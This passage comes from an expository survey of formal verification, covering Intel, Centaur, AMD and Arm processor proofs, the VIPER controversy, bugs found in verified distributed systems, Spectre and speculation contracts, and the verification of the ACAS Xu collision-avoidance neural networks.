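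GL simulates the micro-operations with arbitrary values in RCX and RDX, and the solver checks the result against the specification of SHRD. The proof covers all 2^136 combinations of values for the two registers and the byte that holds the shift amount. Because the framework takes the micro-operations from the current design, the proof usually still works after routine changes such as a new microcode address.

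Proofs of whole instructions found bugs that proofs of individual micro-operations could not. In some microcode, an input that had to be 0 was marked as irrelevant. One variant of an instruction ignored a mask that should have limited which data it changed. Some illegal instructions did not cause an error.

At the time, Centaur had nearly finished verifying the decoder and the execution units, but had proofs of complete instructions for only a small subset of the 3,400 variants. Each proof assumes that the instruction runs without interference from others and that the scheduler and the memory system work. These assumptions remove a large part of the problem, since much of the effort on the FM9801 went into proving that scheduling and interaction were correct.

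### Intel's execution cluster: proof in place of testing

Intel used proof on a larger scale for the first Core i7, whose execution cluster carries out more than 2,700 kinds of micro-operation, calculates memory addresses and detects mispredicted branches. Intel made formal verification the main check on this cluster, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009). Engineers still simulated the cluster early in the project and did some stress testing, but they dropped coverage-driven testing, in which validators list interesting situations and run random inputs until most of them have occurred.

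An instruction with two 80-bit floating-point inputs has 2^160 possible input combinations. In simulation, a model of the full chip ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. All the simulation Intel's server farm ran before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of operation on one real chip.

Most micro-operations needed only symbolic simulation. For the control logic, the verifiers wrote an invariant with roughly 800 parts. It was so large partly because the chip saves power by stopping the clocks of some circuits. If all clocks ran continuously, many facts about the circuits would follow from assumptions about the cluster's input signals. Because a clock may stop, the verifiers had to include these facts in the invariant and prove them. They also automatically checked their assumptions about the rest of the chip during full-chip simulation,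 which exposed many that were wrong or too narrow.

The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people on it at a time. Kaivola and colleagues consider this comparable to a normal testing team, though perhaps slightly larger. Three bugs in the cluster reached the first manufactured chips, the lowest number for any cluster of the design. Full-chip simulation caught two others that the proofs had missed. Three of the five bugs came from incorrect specifications, and the other two were in logic whose proofs were unfinished. In one case the cluster correctly followed its agreed protocol with the memory system, but the protocol itself led to the wrong kind of error report.

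These results show that proof can replace much of the testing of a large component at a reasonable cost. It might not work as well elsewhere on the chip, because Intel had spent a decade developing proofs for arithmetic, which let the verifiers reuse code and methods, and because execution units have relatively clear specifications. The low number of bugs is weaker evidence, since the clusters do different jobs and no second team tested the same cluster conventionally.

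Kaivola and colleagues also explain why adding proof to a full testing programme often seems not worth the effort. Good testing finds most bugs first, so a small proof effort finds nothing new and a thorough one finds only a few more bugs. Proving part of a component doesn't save much testing either, because testers still need to exercise that part to reach situations nobody thought of. Intel could save effort only by relying on proof for the whole component.

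### AMD, Arm and RISC-V

AMD continued to use ACL2 after the K7. *Formal Verification of an Iterative Low-Power x86 Floating-Point Multiplier with Redundant Feedback* (Seidel, 2011) describes a multiplier that sends intermediate results through the same circuit up to three times and cannot accept another multiplication while it does so. Seidel used ACL2 to verify the arithmetic and a commercial model checker to verify the scheduler, which must hold back new instructions during that time. His analysis also led to at least four improvements in the circuit, some of which removed unnecessary logic.

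*Formal Verification of Arithmetic RTL* (Russinoff, 2020) describes how Arm verifies arithmetic circuits using an intermediate model. A verifier writes a shorter version of the circuit by hand in a restricted form of C++. A commercial tool checks that the two are equivalent, a translator turns the shorter version into the language of the ACL2 theorem prover, and ACL2 checks a proof that this version meets the specification. For Arm's floating-point units, the shorter version has about 85% less code than the original.

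Simplifying the model makes the ACL2 proof easier, but it can make the equivalence check harder. In one adder, Russinoff replaced a fast circuit for counting leading zeros with a simple loop in the model. The tool still proved the adder equivalent to its model, but took 22 minutes instead of 2. The method also requires trusting the commercial tool and the translator.

Russinoff notes that theorem proving is uncommon in the chip industry. Companies more often stop after comparing a design with a trusted model, which they have usually tested but not proved correct. If the model contains a mistake, a design with the same mistake will pass the comparison.

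RISC-V is an open instruction set that anyone can use without a licence fee. The model of its basic 32-bit version in *RV32I in ACL2* (Kwan, 2025) has 37 instructions, 32 registers and 2^32 bytes of memory. For each instruction, ACL2 automatically proves a theorem about what one step does. For addition, the theorem is that the step puts the sum of two registers into a third and adds 4 to the program counter, provided the destination is not register 0, which RISC-V fixes at 0.

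Kwan's model corresponds to soft-int in the FM8501 proof. It provides a specification against which someone could verify a chip, an assembler or a program. It has no counterpart to the gate-level interpreter, so its theorems don't show that any RISC-V chip is correct.

### What companies prove and what they test

Intel has continued its approach. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes comprehensive verification of execution engines as standard practice in virtually all Core projects of the previous two decades, and applies the same tools to data leaks like those Spectre exposed. As of October 2026, these accounts of Intel and Arm are five or six years old, and the details may have changed.

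Goel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had completely verified an industrial processor. How much companies prove varies greatly between the parts of a chip:

| Part | How companies check it |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic and other execution units | Proof is routine at Intel and was at Centaur. AMD and Arm have used it regularly for arithmetic |
| Instruction decoder | Centaur had nearly completed a proof. Intel has proved that a decoder finds the boundaries between instructions |
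| Microcode | Mostly testing, with proofs of selected programs. Intel also uses solvers to check that new microcode remains compatible with old |
| Pipeline control | Testing, with some model checking. Arm has used a form that covers runs up to a fixed number of cycles |
| Scheduling, caches and memory | Mostly testing, with proofs of selected parts |
| Translation from register-transfer code to circuit diagrams | Automatic equivalence checks |
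| The whole chip | Simulation before manufacture, then tests on samples |

Engineers test even the units with complete proofs on sample chips, because the proofs treat signals as exact zeros and ones. Kaivola and colleagues say it takes about nine to twelve months to get from the first samples to a chip ready for mass production. During that time engineers look for logical mistakes and for electrical effects that the models don't represent.

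## What proofs left out: VIPER, verified distributed systems and Spectre

Intel's engineers kept testing chips after proving their execution units correct. VIPER, a British microprocessor of the 1980s, had much weaker proofs, but its sellers advertised it as mathematically proved correct.

VIPER stands for Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a research station of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed it for systems in which a computer error could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. VIPER is a 32-bit machine with few instructions and no interrupts. It stops when it meets an illegal instruction or an unexpected overflow, or when memory takes too long to respond.

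*New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip", according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Promotional material advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it".

### Which levels of VIPER had proofs

RSRE described VIPER at four levels. The top level gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers. The major-state level divides an instruction into phases, such as fetching it and reading memory. The block level describes units such as the decoder and the ALU, and the gate level is the manufacturers' netlist. A proof of the design would have to connect the top level to the gates, as the FM9001's does. The actual attempts were as follows:

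| Levels compared | Who compared them, and how | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top and major state | John Cullyer of RSRE, by hand | A "proof" about a description that contained errors |
| Top and major state | Avra Cohn of Cambridge, with HOL | A complete proof, once the errors were gone |
| Top and block | Cohn, with HOL | Unfinished |
| Block and gate | RSRE, by simulation | No proof that the tests covered every case |

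NASA commissioned Computational Logic to review this work. In the resulting *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) call Cohn's complete proof the most satisfying formal work on VIPER. The proof took her six months and more than a million elementary inferences in HOL. She found blatant errors in the major-state description. For example, the check for illegal instructions looked at the previous instruction instead of the one the processor had just fetched. Cullyer's hand proof had missed this error. The chips did not have it, because they were not built from the major-state description, which existed only to help with the proof.

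Even the complete proof shows little about the chip. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* explains that the top level and the major-state level contain the same expression for the ALU. The HOL proof therefore didn't depend on what that expression computes, and the theorem would still hold if VIPER subtracted whenever it should add.

The block level does describe the arithmetic. RSRE had defined each block with functions but had drawn the connections between them, so Cohn first had to write a complete formal description herself. In her first version she swapped the names of two lines. She derived plausible results from it and discovered the mistake only later, when she happened to look through the description.

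She then worked out what the block-level machine does for every type of instruction, but did not get as far as proving that these results match the top level. For addition, that proof would have had to show that two methods agree. The top level lengthens each 32-bit word to 33 bits by repeating its first bit, adds the two, and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. The block level adds the words as they are and keeps the last 32 bits. The methods agree because repeating the first bit adds either 0 or 2^32 to a number, which cannot affect the last 32 bits of the sum. In four bits, for instance, 9 (1001) becomes 25 (11001), and 25 + 5 is 30 (11110). The last four bits are 1110, or 14, which is also 9 + 5.

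A person can quickly see that the levels agree in this case, but HOL had no library of theorems about bit strings, and Cohn's resources were limited. In other cases it was much less clear whether the levels agreed. She gave her results to the VIPER team, who looked them over and found no obvious errors.

Between the blocks and the gates, RSRE relied on a method called intelligent exhaustion. Like the simulation of the FM9001's reset, it uses unknown values to cover many cases at once. More than 6,000 such tests exposed errors in the early designs, but nobody proved that the tests covered every case.

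The method is impractical for arithmetic circuits, because checking the carry of an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2^(n+2) tests, or about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore checked the ALU in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for how the slices fit together. Translation between languages left another gap. RSRE had written the block level in ELLA, a language for simulating hardware, and translated it by hand into LCF_LSM, a predecessor of HOL. Cohn then had to translate that version into HOL. According to *VIPER project*, a review of the whole effort, most of the problems arose in moving from one formalism to another.

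In August 1989, RSRE repeated the low-level checks on a newer version of VIPER with a better tool, which confirmed everything except some comparators with too many inputs. This strengthened the bottom of the chain, but Cohn's proof above it was still unfinished.

The top level also omits some of the features intended to make VIPER safe, including resets and the rule that the processor stops when memory takes too long to respond. It defines addition on strings of bits without relating them to signed numbers, so a programmer could not use it to prove that a program adds two integers correctly. Finishing the proof would not have filled any of these gaps.

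Brock and Hunt concluded that nobody had formally verified VIPER. They were not neutral, since they had worked on the FM8502 and compare VIPER unfavorably with it throughout. But Cohn had reached the same conclusion about her own work. She thought that one advertisement's promise of a proof about "the chip" might just be loose wording, but she wrote that another's claim that RSRE had proved the gate-level design could be called false.

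### The lawsuit

Charter Technologies, a small company near Malvern, obtained a licence to exploit VIPER commercially in January 1988. That April a defence minister told Parliament that he expected critical defence equipment to use the chip from the early 1990s, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates. Cohn delivered her critical report to RSRE a month later. Charter claimed that it did not see her findings until mid-1989.

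*Computer Weekly* reported this in July 1990, in an article that Windley forwarded to other HOL users (*VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*, 1990). By then Teknis, an Australian company designing a VIPER-based control system for railway signals and crossings, was threatening to sue Charter and the Ministry of Defence for misrepresentation. Marconi, which made the circuits, had no commercial orders for them and wanted to discuss with the ministry what anyone could guarantee. The ministry said it depended on how one interpreted the words.

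Charter sold far less than it had hoped, and it sued the Secretary of State for Defence for damages. In May 1991 a minister defended VIPER in Parliament as the "best currently available microprocessor design" for safety-critical uses. He added that nobody had found an error in the design, but that none of the ministry's own safety-critical systems used it (Hansard, 1991). MacKenzie reports that the ministry contested the lawsuit vigorously and that Charter could not stay in business long enough for it to be heard. In June, Hansard recorded a question about Charter's liquidators.

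No court therefore had to decide what "proof" means for a chip. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) argues that a fundamental disagreement about the word lay behind the dispute. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) distinguishes formal proof, in which every step follows an explicit rule of logic, from the rigorous arguments that mathematicians accept. RSRE's claim about the gates is hard to defend in either sense, because Cullyer's argument by hand was wrong and nobody had given an argument that the 6,000 tests were complete.

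### The device and the model

Cohn also asked what a finished proof could have shown. A proof relates two formal descriptions, but people care whether a physical chip does what its designers intended. Nobody can check with certainty that the specification expresses what the designers had in mind. Engineers can observe and measure the chip, but they can't deduce that it matches the implementation model. These limits mattered in practice, because VIPER's descriptions contained errors that were neither intended by the designers nor present in the chips. For a while, the proof effort therefore concerned a machine that nobody had intended or built.

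The philosopher James Fetzer drew a stronger conclusion in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, in September 1988. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A deductive proof shows that a conclusion is true if its premises are.
2. For an abstract machine, the premises are true by definition. One can prove what a program does on such a machine because the machine has no other properties.
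3. A program running on a real computer causes physical events. What happens depends on the circuits, and people learn how circuits behave by observing them.
4. Observation can make a premise very likely, but it cannot rule out an exception.
5. So no proof can guarantee what a program will do on a real computer.

For example, checking eight cases proves the one-bit adder's equation only for a design made of ideal gates. Applying the equation to a piece of silicon also requires assuming that each group of transistors acts like an ideal gate, which no theorem can prove.

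In a 1989 letter to the journal, ten verification researchers objected that Fetzer was attacking a claim that people in their field did not make. The objection is fair for much of the research, and Bevier and colleagues had expressed the same reservation as Fetzer about their own verified stack in 1987. It is less fair for what customers were told, because advertisements promised exactly what Fetzer said was impossible.

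John Kershaw, VIPER's project leader, agreed in his foreword to Brock and Hunt's review that one cannot strictly claim a proof of any physical device, and he described what RSRE did about it. VIPER has circuits that test themselves, and two VIPERs can run as a pair and stop if their results differ. Such a pair protects against breakdowns only if the design is right, because two copies of a faulty design make the same mistake. RSRE was also paying for a second gate-level design in a different technology, to guard against faults in the design software and the factory.

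A more general reply is that Fetzer's argument applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will carry a load also assumes that the steel behaves as the equations describe, a comparison the logician Jon Barwise made in 1989. Few people would conclude that engineers should stop calculating. A Times Higher Education reviewer wrote in *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks* that, to a working programmer, Fetzer's critique "smacks of philosophers dancing on pinheads".

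Despite these replies, Fetzer is right that every statement about a real machine rests partly on observation. But this matters less than his title suggests, because a proof changes which observations a user has to rely on. Without the FM9001 proof, a user has to trust that thousands of gates together carry out the instruction set, and testing can sample only a tiny part of that behavior. With the proof, the user relies instead on individual gates behaving like their models. Individual gates are simpler and better understood, and manufacturers have tested them in enormous numbers.

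Cohn's objections are more useful in practice because they lead to specific questions. She wanted anyone who calls a device "verified" to state which levels the proof relates, which behaviours the specification leaves out, and what the proof assumes about normal operation. She also guessed, though she claimed no expertise in reliability, that the correctness of an abstract design contributed rather little to the safety of real systems. One of her reasons was that designers, verifiers and manufacturers worked from different texts. That was true of VIPER, but it does not apply where the verifiers' tools read the engineers' own code, as Centaur's did.

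### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

VIPER's proofs were incomplete. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed systems whose proofs were finished. A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages, often to keep copies of the same data. The three systems were IronFleet from Microsoft Research, Verdi from the University of Washington and Chapar from MIT. IronFleet's proofs use an SMT solver, and the other two use Coq, a prover that the user directs by hand.

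In each system, the proof covers the protocol the computers use to coordinate. An unverified layer of code connects the verified code to the network and the disk. The proof relies on assumptions about this layer, for instance that messages arrive unaltered.

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and tested it, looking for places where such assumptions fail. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
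|---|---|---|
| Unverified code around the proved part | 11 | A Verdi client could hide a second command inside a request |
| Specification | 3 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 2 | A crash of the solver could make IronFleet's tools report success |

When Verdi turned requests into text, a line break inside a piece of data looked the same as the end of a command, so the server would execute whatever followed it. The verified protocol then copied the result to every computer. In Chapar, the network could deliver a message twice, and the unverified code passed on both copies, although the proof assumed no duplicates.

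The specification bug in IronFleet is different because the program behaved correctly. It kept a record of its replies so that a repeated request, such as one to add £100 to an account, would not take effect twice. But the specification didn't require this record, so a programmer could have removed it and the program would still have passed verification. A good way to look for such gaps is to break the program on purpose and check whether verification fails.

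Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, but they did find protocol errors in the bug reports of similar unverified systems. This suggests that the proofs achieved their purpose, since distributed protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The comparison is loose, however, because the verified systems were research prototypes with few users, while many people had used the unverified ones for years and had time to report problems.

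The total of 16 is also a poor guide to how many bugs a verified system usually has, because Fonseca and colleagues looked where they expected to find some. The locations are more informative, because most of the bugs were in a small amount of code at the boundary of the proof, where testers can concentrate. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for this purpose that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

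### How Spectre reads a secret

Researchers announced two attacks on processors, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Both exploit the fact that processors, like the FM9801, start work they may have to throw away. Both also involve the cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. A program can tell whether data is in the cache by measuring how long it takes to read.

Suppose an operating system contains a routine that receives a number x from another program. The routine checks that x is less than 16. If so, it reads the byte at position x of a table A, and then reads the entry of a larger table B whose position is that byte. With x = 1000 the check fails, so the routine should read nothing. But suppose that the memory 1,000 places after the start of A contains a byte of a password, with the value 83. An attack could proceed as follows:

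1. The attacker calls the routine many times with small values of x, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker clears B from the cache and calls the routine with x = 1000.
3. While the processor waits for the limit of 16 to arrive from memory, it guesses that the check will succeed. It reads the secret 83, then reads entry 83 of B, which goes into the cache.
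4. The limit arrives. The processor discards both results and continues as if it had never read them.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 entries of B. Entry 83 might take 40 clock cycles and the others 200, so the secret is 83.

This simplified version assumes that the attacker can also read B and that B's entries are far enough apart for the cache to store them separately. Meltdown works without a wrong guess about a branch, because on the processors it affects, an instruction that reads forbidden memory passes the value to the following instructions before the processor raises an error. The processor then discards the results, but the cache still shows which value the instruction read.

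### Why a correct processor can leak

A processor that leaks in this way can satisfy a theorem like the FM8501's. Let p₁ be a starting state in which the secret is 83, and p₂ a state that is the same except that the secret is 84. For n instructions, the theorem gives two equations:

specification(p₁, n) = visible(hardware(p₁, c₁))

specification(p₂, n) = visible(hardware(p₂, c₂))

The function `visible` drops everything that is not part of the programmer's view, including the cache. The registers and memory have the right contents whatever the discarded instructions left in the cache, so both equations are true. The numbers of clock cycles, c₁ and c₂, can be any values that make the equations true. If they differ, someone who can measure the time accurately enough can tell the two secrets apart.

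Neither run breaks a rule on its own. The leak is a difference between the two runs, but the theorem covers only one run at a time. The cache is also deliberately left out of the specification, so that designers can change it without affecting any program's results.

A real attacker usually measures time inside a program, by reading the processor's timer into a register. Although registers are visible, a specification that does not count clock cycles cannot determine the timer's value. It can treat the value as an outside event supplied by an oracle. The theorem then holds for every possible reading, including those that reveal the secret.

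These attacks showed how much a proof of correct results could leave out. They did not refute a proof of a commercial processor, since nobody had a complete one. They also affected proofs about software. seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, has a proof that it keeps information in one part of a system from reaching another, but the proof had always excluded leaks through timing because its model of the machine contains no clock.

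### Adding leakage to the specification

A specification can say what a processor may reveal as well as what it computes. Guarnieri, Köpf, Reineke and colleagues (2021) define such specifications in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*. A contract assigns to each run of a program a list of observations that the processor is allowed to reveal. Let contract(p) be this list for a run that starts in state p, and attacker(p) what an attacker can actually observe, such as the changing contents of the cache. A processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every two starting states,

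contract(p₁) = contract(p₂) implies attacker(p₁) = attacker(p₂)

If an attacker cannot distinguish two runs under the contract, the hardware must not make them distinguishable either. This condition compares two runs, which the FM8501's theorem could not do.

One possible contract exposes the instruction order and memory addresses of a correct execution. In the example with x = 1000, a correct execution reads neither A nor B. The list of observations is therefore the same whether the secret is 83 or 84, but the cache contents differ. A processor open to Spectre violates this contract, so its designers would have to change the processor to satisfy it.

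A weaker contract also reveals the addresses that the processor uses after a wrong guess. The lists now differ, because one contains the address of entry 83 and the other the address of entry 84. The same processor can satisfy this contract, but under it programmers have to prevent the leak by keeping secrets out of the longer list, for instance by adding an instruction that makes the processor wait for the result of the check.

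In 2023, Wang, Mohr, von Gleissenthall and colleagues proved such contracts at the register-transfer level for three simple open-source RISC-V processors that execute instructions in order. Tan, Yang, Bourgeat and colleagues (2025), in *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, extended the approach to processors that execute instructions out of order. Their method found attacks on insecure designs and produced complete proofs for some secure ones. All of these designs are much smaller than a current commercial processor. The research project *SaTC CORE Small Formal Verification Techniques For Microprocessor Security Vulnerabilities and Trojans* starts instead from the older kind of theorem and proposes a specification that includes the part of the hardware that an attack uses.

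Outsiders can't prove anything about a commercial chip whose design is secret, but they can test it against a contract. Revizor, a tool from Microsoft, runs random programs on pairs of inputs that the contract treats as indistinguishable, and checks whether they leave different traces in the cache. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt, Fournet and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test the boundaries between programs, operating systems and virtual machines, and found new leaks in AMD processors, which AMD disclosed in July 2025.

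Instruction sets have also begun to include guarantees about timing. A RISC-V extension lists instructions whose duration must not depend on the data they process, and Intel and Arm offer modes with similar guarantees. These help programmers who write encryption software, but they do not prevent Spectre attacks.

A contract can be incomplete. In 2022 researchers presented Hertzbleed, an attack on processors that adjust their clock speed according to the power they consume. Power consumption depends slightly on the data, so a program can take longer for one secret than for another even if it uses the same number of clock cycles. A model that measures time in cycles cannot represent that difference in time.

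### Four kinds of failure

The Cambridge course slides *Modelling Hardware* list inaccurate models, manufacturing defects and specifications that miss what users need as limits of formal proof. With manufacturing defects counted as a mismatch between model and object, these are two kinds of failure. The cases above add faulty tools and exaggerated claims:

| Kind of failure | Cases | What can reveal it |
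|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing specification | IronFleet's repeated requests, VIPER's memory time-out, Spectre | Breaking the design on purpose to see if the proof fails, and attacks by outsiders |
| Inaccurate model | The 11 bugs around the verified code, Cohn's swapped lines | Tests of the real system, especially at the edge of the proof |
| Faulty tools | IronFleet's false reports of success, Cullyer's hand proof | A second, independent check of the proof |
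| Claims wider than the theorem | VIPER's advertisements | Comparing the claim with the theorem and its assumptions |

Faulty tools caused the least trouble in these cases, and the remedy is well understood. Cohn favoured a common format for finished proofs, so that a program at another site could check them. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small. Centaur followed the same principle in using a separate checker for its SAT solver.

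Specifications are harder to check because there is often nothing formal to compare them with. Mistakes in them also caused most of the late bugs in Intel's execution cluster. The register-transfer designs of processors vulnerable to Spectre already included the caches and the wrong guesses, and a simulation could have shown the leak, but nobody had written a requirement that forbade it.

An instruction set that leaves out timing is an incomplete specification for a chip designer, but for someone proving that a program keeps a secret, it is an inaccurate model of the machine that will run the program. When two proofs share an interface, as Piton's and the FM9001's do, both leave out whatever the interface leaves out, and so does the combined proof.

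## ACAS Xu: proofs about small neural networks

In every case so far, engineers had decided what each part of the design was for, but nobody decides this for the parts of a neural network. Its developers choose the number of units and the connections between them, and a training procedure then adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The whole network can still have a specification if its inputs and outputs have a clear meaning, even though no single weight has one. The standard example is a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

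### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. ACAS X is a newer design for the same task, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. An early version of ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts that certified aircraft computers would have enough memory. Engineers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined the resulting 45 networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

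Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advice, which has five possibilities, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which is divided into nine steps.

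Each network has 300 units, arranged in six layers between the inputs and outputs. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, then adds the results and a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such units, called rectified linear units (ReLUs), are very common. Each network has about 13,000 weights, which is tiny by today's standards.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but tests cannot cover the networks completely because the inputs vary continuously and an error could lie between any two tested cases. Engineers can write requirements as formulas because the inputs are physical quantities. For example, a formula can require that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. The implementation model is also unusually close to the actual implementation, because it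 consists of the same weights the aircraft's computer would use.

### A network with two units

A much smaller network shows what makes such proofs hard. Let the inputs x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Suppose the specification is that y is at most 3. The quickest check is to calculate an interval for each quantity in turn. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the property. It adds the maximum values of h1 and h2, which cannot occur together, since h1 is 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 is 2 only when x2 is −1.

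To get the exact answer, one can split on which units are active, meaning that their output is not cut off at zero:

| h1 | h2 | y | Largest value of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Active | Zero | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Zero | Active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Zero | Zero | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the property holds. Within each case the network is a linear formula, and efficient methods can find its maximum. But the number of cases can double with each added unit, so two units give four cases and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network give up to 2^300, a number with 91 digits.

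Hunt's adders have even more cases, but induction covered them because every column has the same circuit. Each unit in a trained network has its own weights, so an engineer can't prove one unit correct and reuse the proof for the others, as with a one-bit adder. The layers also have no specifications of their own. A verifier has to analyze the network as a whole and start again after retraining changes the weights.

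### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. The problem that SAT solvers work on is also NP-complete.

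The difficulty arises because a network can encode any logical formula. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1, and the unit ReLU(c − a − b) represents the condition "a or b or not c". When each variable is 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 if the condition is false (a and b are 0, c is 1) and 0 otherwise. The term x − ReLU(2x − 1), added for each variable x, excludes values in between because it is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise.

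Let the network's output be the sum of all these terms. The output is 0 exactly when every variable is 0 or 1 and every condition holds, so the property "the output is always greater than 0" is false exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every SAT problem quickly. This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that engineers train may be easier to verify.

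### How Reluplex searches

Existing solvers did poorly on the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues tested four SMT solvers and Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, the other two answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Their own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per question.

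An SMT solver can treat each ReLU as a choice between two linear cases. Its SAT part picks a case for each unit, and its arithmetic part checks whether any input fits those choices, usually with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex postpones the choices. It stores each unit's total input and its output as separate variables and at first ignores the ReLU relation between them. Simplex finds values that satisfy all the other constraints. Reluplex then corrects the units that violate the ReLU relation, one at a time, which may put other values out of range.

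For example, suppose Reluplex is searching for an input to the small network that gives y = 3.5. It might begin with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1.5 while x1 and x2 are both 0. Repairing h1 requires x1 + x2 = 2, so both inputs must be 1. But then x1 − x2 is 0, which does not match h2 = 1.5, and repairing h2 breaks h1 again. After working on the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the search into two cases, one where that unit is active and one where it is inactive. Here every branch ends in a contradiction.

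Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, which often settles other units without further splits. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the rest. When a contradiction depends only on an early split, the solver can also discard all the later ones at once. Property 1 in the table below took about 1.5 million splits across all the networks, far fewer than 2^300.

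| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each | 11 hours |
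| 5. With the intruder near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | Proved for 1 network each | 83 hours |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on 1 network | |
| 8. With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

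The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be a problem with the specification. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after an earlier turn they may advise another turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable. The ten properties together cover only part of what the networks do, whereas the FM9001's specification gives the result of every instruction.

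### Bound propagation, and branch and bound

Most of today's leading verifiers begin with bounds, which they improve by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. In the small network, x1 + x2 lies between −2 and 2. Over that range, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Therefore

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

Adding the two cancels the x2 terms and gives y ≤ x1 + 2. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. Linear bounds thus prove the original property without a split, which plain intervals could not do. For any unit whose total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u·(z − l)/(u − l). Repeating this layer by layer is called bound propagation, and it takes little more than matrix multiplication.

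The method still fails for the stronger property that y is at most 2.5. A verifier can then divide the inputs into smaller boxes and compute new bounds for each, a method called branch and bound. Here x2 keeps its full range:

| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | Finished |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | Split again |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | Finished |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | Finished |

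Three boxes are enough to prove the property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that alpha-beta-CROWN, the most successful verifier of this kind, processes tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor.

Dividing boxes works well with five inputs but not with the thousands of inputs of an image classifier. For a classifier, a verifier can instead split on whether a unit is active, as Reluplex does, and compute bounds for each branch. In the small network, if h1 is zero, the bound on h2 already gives y ≤ 2, so only the branch where h1 is active needs a split on h2. This leaves three cases instead of four. In networks with hundreds of units, such savings determine whether a proof is possible.

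*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of alpha-beta-CROWN by its developers. "Alpha" refers to bounds that the program improves by adjusting their slopes. For example, any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z). Setting α to 0 for both units shows that y is at least 0, while setting it to 1 shows only that y is at least 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. "Beta" refers to a method that takes into account the condition of a split, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0.

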